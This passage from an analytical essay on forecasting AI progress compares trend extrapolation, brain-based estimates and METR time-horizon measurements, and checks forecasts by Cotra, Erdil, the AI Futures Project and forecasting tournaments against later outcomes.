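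The example also leaves out measurement error, because it treats the present state of AI as known. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned more than three doublings, and an insider's private test result is imprecise too.

### Three uses of the word interpolation

Interpolating sounds safer than extrapolating, and between two known points it is. If capability follows a random walk and a forecaster knows it at two times $T$ months apart, the variance $t$ months after the earlier one is

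$$s^2\,\frac{t(T-t)}{T}$$

This is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it reaches $s^2T/4$. The drift does not appear in the formula because the two known points fix the average slope between them. People use "interpolation" for several different exercises, and the formula properly applies to only one of them.

An insider interpolates in this strict sense when estimating what lies between the last public model and an unreleased one that the company has already measured. Suppose the unreleased model comes out in six months. The insider's variance for the best public model three months from now is $1.5s^2$. An outsider extrapolating those three months from 24 months of data has a variance of $3.4s^2$, so the insider's band is a third narrower. To forecast anything beyond the unreleased model, the insider has to extrapolate like everyone else. The insider also needs to know the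 release date, which the company can change.

A forecaster may instead know, or think they know, how much is needed to reach an endpoint but not when AI will get there. The usual endpoint is the human brain, whose computing power gives a rough idea of how much might be enough for human-level AI. This looks like interpolation because there is a point at each end, but the formula needs $T$, and $T$ is exactly what the forecaster is trying to find. They have to get it from a trend. Even if they knew both the required level and the true drift, the shocks would still make the arrival date uncertain. For a milestone $L$ doublings away,

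$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{L}{\mu} \qquad\qquad \text{variance of the wait} = \frac{L\,s^2}{\mu^3}$$

With $s$ at 0.3 again, five doublings take 35 months with a standard deviation of about 12 months at the slower pace, and 20 months with a standard deviation of about 5 months at the faster one. Uncertainty about the drift adds to both spreads. The forecaster knows from the endpoint how far to extend the trend, but no longer has the mathematical advantage of interpolation.

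A forecaster can also start from a date that someone else has asserted and work backwards. Ryan Greenblatt does this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, filling in the milestones that would have to come before powerful AI in March 2027, a date he considers very unlikely. For a date 16 months away, the formula gives a variance of $4s^2$ at the halfway point, compared with $10.7s^2$ for someone who extrapolates eight months from 24 months of data. The band is 39% narrower, but only because the forecaster has assumed that the date is correct. The exercise is still a useful test, for outsiders as well as insiders, because it turns a distant claim into several nearer ones, and if AI misses those, the distant date becomes less likely.

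### Erdil's argument against starting from what AI can do

All of this assumes there is a trend to extend. In March 2025 Erdil argued in a newsletter for Epoch AI that there isn't one for the most important questions. He thinks trends are often the more reliable guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do a little. For tasks it can't do at all, or does very badly, he would reason from how hard the task is, judging that by what the human brain needs to do it, how much training data exists, and how many resources it takes to tell good attempts from bad ones.

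The trend formula can't give a date if the present level is zero, because the number of doublings to any target is then infinite. If AI scores 1% on a benchmark, a straight line through its scores might put human performance decades or centuries away, but Erdil points out that scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks people who extrapolate from present abilities will badly underestimate how fast AI advances and how widely it spreads.

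His historical examples begin with Hanson's survey of experts on how far their fields had come toward human-level AI. According to Overcoming Bias' *AI Progress Estimate*, the typical answer was 5 to 10% of the distance in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, the rest would take 180 to 380 years, and AI would have covered only another 4 to 7% between 2012 and 2026. That looks far too low for a period in which AI became able to complete software tasks that take professionals many hours. The answers Hanson collected later also cast doubt on a constant rate. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that 44% of those who answered his question about acceleration said progress was speeding up, as did 67% in a larger survey in 2016.

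Erdil's next example is an influential 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne on which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. That was true of most software at the time, but neural networks then learned many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. By the late 2010s, economists were describing AI as a machine for making cheap predictions. That description fit the systems of 2012 to 2019, but it too was soon out of date, once models began to write text and produce images. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

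The most recent case is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation saves 30% of labor costs on these tasks, and labor is about half of total costs, so the total saving is 15%. Producing the same output for 85% of the cost is a productivity gain of 17.6%, which adds about 0.8% overall when applied to 4.6% of tasks. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects to the 20%, which is based on what language models looked able to do in 2023 and stays fixed for a decade. Acemoglu's ten years aren't over, so the estimate's failure is still only a prediction.

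Erdil starts from the fact that brains exist rather than from present AI abilities. He lists what should be enough to build a neural network that can do any cognitive task a person can do. Running it would take about $10^{15}$ operations per second, a common estimate for the brain. Training it would take about $10^{24}$ operations, because a person has lived roughly a billion seconds by age 30. It would need no more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. It would also need a good enough learning algorithm, which Erdil expects to be much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit based on the size of the genome. He thinks someone could find this algorithm with far fewer than $10^{45}$ operations of trial and error, an upper bound on the useful computation evolution could have done.

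By 2025, developers had enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data. They lacked the algorithm. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find it could be anything between what humanity had already spent, perhaps $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$ operations, and $10^{45}$, with every power of ten equally likely. He expects the total spent to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Counting from $10^{30}$, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is

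$$\frac{\log_{10} 1000}{\log_{10}(10^{45}/10^{30})} = \frac{3}{15} = 20\%$$

Erdil halves this to 10% in case the whole approach is wrong. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the model, which evolution could not do as easily.

The argument also implies that AI should catch up with humans sooner in scientific reasoning than in physical work, because humans have had a very long time to evolve good algorithms for seeing and moving, and very little for science. One of the studies behind Acemoglu's figures had instead treated a need for scientific skill as protection against automation. GPT-6 Astra's results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fit Erdil's prediction well.

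### The case for trends

Erdil's historical examples are weaker evidence against extrapolating trends than they seem. Frey and Osborne described the AI of their day and assumed that future AI would be much the same, as did Acemoglu. None of them extended a measured rate of progress. Hanson did extrapolate, but from experts' impressions of how far they had come, not from measurements. The examples show that present abilities are a bad guide to future ones, which is compatible with extrapolating a broader measure. The time horizon is an attempt at such a measure. A month-long task may be impossible for today's AI, but it lies on the same scale as hour-long tasks, so AI's present level on that scale isn't zero. One scale may not be able to cover both kinds of task, but Erdil's examples don't settle that.

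An extrapolation's endpoint can also be wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does $10^{13}$ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it around 2010, bringing human-level AI. As Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same approach with $10^{16}$ operations and got 2029, which is now in the middle of the range that many forecasters consider likely. The two brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, which alone shifts the predicted date by 15 years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

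The figure Erdil uses is better researched but still uncertain. For Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. He concluded only that $10^{15}$ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. Yudkowsky argues that a better design would need far less, because neurons are slow and noisy and evolution had little time to refine the brain's software for general intelligence. If he is right, AI could match people well before it has the brain's computing power, and forecasts that assume it needs that much would give too late a date.

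Yudkowsky's broader objection is that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Only the first has a graph that forecasters can extend with any confidence. Moravec predicted the available computing power almost exactly, but his AGI forecast was still wrong.

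Brain-based forecasts still get their dates from a trend. Erdil's 20% assumes that cumulative computation will increase a thousandfold by 2030. A hundredfold increase would give 13%, and a ten-thousandfold increase 27%. Changing the range also changes the result. Starting the range at $10^{26}$ operations instead of $10^{30}$ gives 16%, and lowering the upper limit from $10^{45}$ to $10^{40}$ gives 30%. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best-known brain-based model, Cotra's biological anchors, failed because of this dependence on a trend, as its estimates of the computing power needed held up much better than its assumption about how fast algorithms would improve.

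Erdil's own forecasts show that knowing the brain's resources does little to fix a date. In the 2023 dialogue, his median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away. In early 2025 he put the complete automation of such jobs 30 years away, explaining that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and singling out the growth of AI companies' revenue. That April, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work.

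## Trend and compute models checked against later measurements

METR published its first time-horizon trend in March 2025 and has measured new models since, so readers can check how well extrapolating it would have worked. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps of a programmer's work, such as guessing which file holds a password, and take a person up to 30 seconds. Another 97 range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to projects of about 30 hours, and seven are open-ended machine learning problems rated at eight hours each. The team collected over 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, and tested 13 models released since 2019. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, with a 95%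 interval of 171 to 249 days.

The team added the very short tasks late. At first it had only nine models, all from 2023 and 2024, and their horizons doubled about every six months. But the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, and the team didn't want to extrapolate from a trend that changed so much with the starting year. Adding older models would help, but those failed at everything that takes a person more than a minute, so the team added tasks that take a few seconds. The resulting six-year trend agreed well with the one for 2023 to 2025. The trend for the 2024 models alone was still much faster, at 104 days per doubling on the full set of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues reported it as an alternative in which they had much less confidence.

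The long trend gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031 for AI with a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The recent trend gave earlier dates, with half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

### How later models compared with the two trends

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, came out in February 2025 and had a horizon of about an hour. The table projects that horizon forward at both doubling times and compares the results with METR's estimates for four later models. The first three estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks.

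| Model | Released | At 212 days per doubling | At 104 days per doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 6.2 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 10 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

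The fast trend falls within all four intervals, and the slow trend falls below all of them. The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the starting value is also uncertain (the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes) and the same unusually easy or hard tasks affect every model's score. Still, by February 2026 the slow trend was too low by a factor of four.

Nobody could have known this from the data in the summer of 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5 on the original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes, which was between the two trends and compatible with both. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had seen reasonable arguments that it would reach eight hours by then if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement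 learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). They did scale it up, but he saw no very large jumps and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before.

The faster trend became clear between late January and late February 2026. METR first enlarged its task set to 228, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. Much of that change came from re-estimating existing models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. After Claude Opus 4.6, it was hard to defend seven months as the current doubling time.

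By May the best models were too good for METR's tasks, and on November 20 METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

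If a working week is 40 hours, the fast trend came close. Extended from February 2025 to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use, it gives 44 hours, while the slow trend gives about 6. Two more doublings at the fast pace would take AI to a working month in the spring of 2027, a year and a half before the start of the 80% interval that Kwa and colleagues drew from the long trend. They said that their interval did not account for future changes in the pace, which were one of their two largest sources of uncertainty.

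They also suggested that the pace might have changed because companies had begun to train models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. This training could either keep producing gains or give a single boost that fades, and so far the gains have not faded. Kwa and colleagues expected a further acceleration once horizons reached tens of hours and AI could do much of the work of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes roughly this at one company.

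### How noisy the horizons are

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is so wide because the model failed few of METR's tasks, and METR needs plenty of failures to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying that when the organisation calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it".

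Statistical choices also matter more when so few tasks are informative. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a term in the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones.

The doubling time is much more robust than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without assuming that the human times are exactly known. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that half the people failed can look shorter than it is. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the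 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, which could change the doubling time too.

Equal ratios on the time scale may not mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI directly from the models' results. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have exaggerated the acceleration at the time. But it can't account for the later rise from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which was entirely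 above that range and doubled the horizon about every 96 days.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra, who has since joined METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on January 14. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of December. She thought the recent pace might be faster but wasn't sure, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was around 40. She noted on Planned Obsolescence that METR would probably be unable to measure a 40-hour horizon properly.

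Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. Its estimated 12 hours was more than halfway from 5 to 24, measured in doublings, with almost eleven months left in the year. On March 5, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median was no longer plausible. She put little weight on the exact estimate and more on the underlying results. Of 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

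Cotra's original forecast went wrong because she saw two candidate trends but adjusted only slightly towards the faster one, from 20 hours to 24. Her median amounts to a doubling every 161 days. METR's old data gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, which would have led to about 51 hours by the end of the year. The 89-day doubling time that METR published two weeks after her forecast would have led to 86. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is at about her 80th percentile, and another 3.6-month doubling after September would bring that near 80 hours by New Year. Her January median was therefore much too low, though her March guess may turn out slightly high.

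Cotra's forecast for a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was also too low, but by less. The index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. In January the best model scored 154 and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of 20 points in ten months.

She also made ten predictions about specific feats, in five pairs. She gave the easier feat of each pair about an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and the harder one about 20%, so she expected about four of the easier feats and one of the harder. In August Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her provisional scores:

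| Field | Easier feat (80%) | Harder feat (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Film | Make a coherent four-minute video: not quite | Make a festival-quality short film: not done |
| Game design | Write a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Write a game as good as the best of its kind: not done |
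| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

With four and a half months to go, two of the easier feats had clearly happened, a third probably had, and the video looked likely to follow. Among the harder feats, only the mathematics paper was in doubt. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. She judged that AI had beaten the prediction in spirit, since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

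These scores fit Cotra's stated probabilities well, though ten predictions are too few to show much. She estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. She added that she had picked feats that are easy to specify, and that such feats tend to be easier for AI. The results also varied by field. Mathematics was far ahead of her expectations and logistics was roughly on schedule, so extrapolating from either one would have predicted the other poorly.

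### Biological anchors

In 2020, while at Open Philanthropy, Cotra drafted her best-known forecast, a report estimating when someone could afford to train a transformative AI.

Like Erdil, Cotra assumed that running such an AI takes about as much computation as the brain performs. Training takes far more, and she used several anchors to estimate how much. The lowest was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and the highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. The anchors in between were based on how much data neural networks need. They depended on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long the AI must act before it can find out whether it did well. Learning from projects that last months requires vastly more computation than learning from feedback every few seconds. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one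 probability distribution.

She turned this into dates using three trends: the price of computation, the amount a developer would spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation required. Her median date was about 2050.

It is too early to judge that date, but Scott Alexander checked the report's inputs on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026. He thought the report was right about most of what its critics disputed, including the value of scaling up neural networks, and that its assumptions about spending and chip prices held up fairly well. Its estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low.

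A rough calculation shows how much this one input matters. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of GDP, and that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every two to three years. If $a$ is that last halving time in years, the effective computing power a developer can afford (adjusted for better algorithms) grows each year by a factor of

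$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/a}$$

With $a$ at 2.5 years, the growth factor is about 2.5. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Setting $a$ to eight months raises the growth factor to 5.3. If the required computation and everything else stay the same, the median moves from about 2052 to the mid-2030s.

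Better judgement might not have made the forecast accurate. In the discussion under his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed out that Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from. That study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. Cotra rounded this towards slower progress, but Alexander argues that rounding the other way would still have given a date far too late. In the rough calculation above, a 16-month halving time gives a date in the early 2040s.

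A commenter suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's 2020 forecast, and that if she had used a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. As evidence, he cited her 2022 update, which shortened her timelines through about five changes to the model, none of them a plain increase in algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes mostly to thinking and talking with people. The update shows that the model had enough adjustable parts to give an earlier date in 2020, but not that she adjusted them to please anyone. A single bad estimate that nobody could check is a simpler explanation and accounts for most of the error.

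### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its parameters with each revision, so readers can see why its dates moved. The forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 extrapolated the 80% time horizon from a starting value of about 15 minutes and allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

In December 2025 the group replaced this with a larger model, in which computing power and research effort produce effective compute, and effective compute determines when an Automated Coder arrives. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Most of the delay came from a modelling change, in which the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would contribute to AI research before coding is fully automated. Measured horizons grew faster than their long-run trend in 2025, so the later date was not a sign of disappointing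 AI progress.

Then the dates moved back.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New horizon data, shorter doubling time, lower requirement |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods alongside the time horizon |

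AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April revision. It had switched to METR's new set of tasks and added three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

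A simple exponential shows the relative size of the last two changes. The best 80% horizon at the time was about an hour and a half. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings, which is 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. The faster pace, which came from a measured trend, therefore saves 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year, a judgement about the endpoint that no measurement could confirm, saves another six.

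By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons as an anchor. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* adds two others: AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. The authors prefer uplift, and their simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

$$\text{months to Automated Coder} = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

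Here $d$ is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

The endpoint is easier to reason about than a time horizon, but the starting point is harder to measure. A METR study found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average speedup factor of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and a value of 4 gives September 2027.

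The doubling time comes partly from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4, which means a doubling every two months. The authors lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the newer survey followed an unusually strong model. They think employees probably overstate the effect, but argue that a constant bias wouldn't change the growth rate much. That is reasonable if the bias is constant, but enthusiasm after an impressive release would increase it, and in the survey this would look the same as accelerating uplift.

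The three methods gave surprisingly similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set each method's parameters without seeing the other results. Even with the same evidence, the authors' forecasts had very different tails. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Brendan Halstead, the third author, reached 90% only in 2050 and Lifland in 2070. Their forecasts moved earlier again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic.

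### The dispute over the faster-than-exponential curve

Much of the criticism of the April 2025 model concerned its "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The model assigned this curve a large share of the probability. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, with the curve as a main target.

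titotal's central objection was that the curve goes to infinity at a nearly fixed date, however capable AI is today. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$\frac{D\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})}{0.1}$$

When $D$ is 4.5 months, roughly the forecast's central value, the doublings take at most 45 months in total, however many there are. AI that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches one working year in 34 months, and AI that starts at 15 seconds reaches it in 39. A starting horizon sixty times shorter therefore adds only five months, whereas it would add 27 months on an ordinary exponential. The forecast's date barely depends on present abilities and comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal saw little in the data to justify that shape over others.

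The authors replied by accepting several of the technical criticisms and revising the model, but they still treated superexponential growth as a serious possibility. Their main argument for it is conceptual. An AI that can do every task people can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument in METR's original paper.

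Cotra suggests that AI that reliably handles two-week tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the parts. She reasons that several people can usefully share a month-long project, though not a small bug fix, and that work lasting years is nearly always a collection of shorter jobs. She doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly into such short tasks might itself take two months, but she thinks it could accomplish a lot in software.

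The disagreement is about when the acceleration starts. Even if it must start before AI can do year-long projects, it need not have started when the time horizon was 15 minutes. The data up to March 2025 was evidence against such an early start. METR reported that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

Later data haven't supported the superexponential curve either. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread (tdo, 2025), a reader noted in August 2025 that GPT-5 had reached an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the superexponential line in *AI 2027*'s chart required four hours by the end of that year. The best models were still at about three hours in September 2026. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the milder curve in the formula above would have given seven hours by then, and a constant doubling time of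 4.5 months would have given four. At 50% success, the doubling time has stayed at three to four months since early 2025, with no clear sign of shrinking.

So titotal was right to doubt the superexponential curve, at least for tasks of up to a few days. The authors were right that progress would be much faster than the seven-month trend. A single speed-up around 2024 followed by steady growth fits the measurements better than continuous acceleration. Cotra's argument would apply to tasks of a week or more, though, and METR has only begun to measure those. The August update lists disagreement over the superexponential as a major weakness of time-horizon forecasts, and one advantage of using coding uplift instead is that the shape of its trend matters less.

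### Errors in the data, the trend and the endpoint

At 104 days per doubling, METR's 20% correction shifts a predicted date by about a month, and a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times shifts it by four months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the top of its interval, every later milestone would come eight months sooner. These errors don't grow as the target gets further away.

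The choice of trend had much larger effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, and reaching a horizon of one working month takes 7.4 doublings, which would last until the middle of 2029 at the slow pace and until April 2027 at the fast one. Kwa and colleagues had calculated this sensitivity in advance. For a forecast starting from OpenAI's o1, halving the measured horizon would delay the working month by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Cotra's 2026 forecast had a smaller error of the same kind. The error in biological anchors was larger, because an underestimated rate of algorithmic progress added some 15 years to the forecast. In each of these cases the forecaster expected progress to be slower than it was. The superexponential forecast also assumed the wrong trend, but it expected progress to be faster than it was.

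Endpoint errors are harder to find because AI has not yet reached the endpoints. At the fast pace, an Automated Coder arrives 18 months later if it needs an 80% horizon of three years rather than one month. The gap between METR's tasks and real work could matter about as much. METR's maintainers fixed problems in their software 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors whose times define the scale, because they already knew the code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

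A constant gap of that size would make a forecast date about a year and a half later. Kwa and colleagues found some support for a constant gap: models did worse on messier tasks, but improved on them about as quickly as on tidy ones. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Four months of data is too little to settle the question, but if Naam is right, even a perfect forecast of METR's measurements would give dates for automated research that are too early, by a growing margin.

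METR's November results also suggest that a long horizon may not be enough. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a normal part of its researchers' work, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

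## Tournaments and panels whose questions have resolved

Groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, as the trend models did. Four exercises since 2021 recorded forecasts that can now be compared with outcomes. The participants ranged from eminent scientists to newsletter readers, and they forecast from a few months to several years ahead.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

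In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his own group had released. AI could then solve about 7% of MATH. According to the blog post *AI's bewildering rate of change*, the forecasters expected 12.7% a year later. The actual score was 50.3%, an improvement about four times as large as they had predicted on the log-odds scale. They had not expected a score that high until 2025, and even that forecast had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly bold.

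The forecasters also underestimated AI's score on MMLU, predicting 57% when the result was 68%. AI fell short of their forecast on only one benchmark, which measured robustness.

Hypermind's software may explain some of this, because it limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who had taken part, guessed in a comment under Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* that a wider range would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. AI experts, among whom Steinhardt counted himself, had done no better. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt 2022) discusses what people should and shouldn't conclude from the miss.

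Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year and compared them with those on Hypermind and Metaculus. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month of information and could read Steinhardt's published predictions, but *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) still ranks them below Metaculus. Their range for MATH was narrow and contained the outcome, but the outcome for MMLU was far outside their range. The year before, both outcomes had been far outside their ranges.

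### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants revised their forecasts over four stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments. For questions too distant to score against outcomes, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

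Four of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about AI capabilities. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
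| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the Bayes factor in the experts' favour would be about 65. But rapid progress in language models drove all four results, and if they count as one question, the factor is only about 3. Few AI experts took part. Hadshar reports that nine gave a date for advanced AI and five answered the question about Nick Bostrom affirming AGI, compared with about 30 superforecasters on each.

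The superforecasters did better on green technology, although both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

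Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat simple trend extrapolation.

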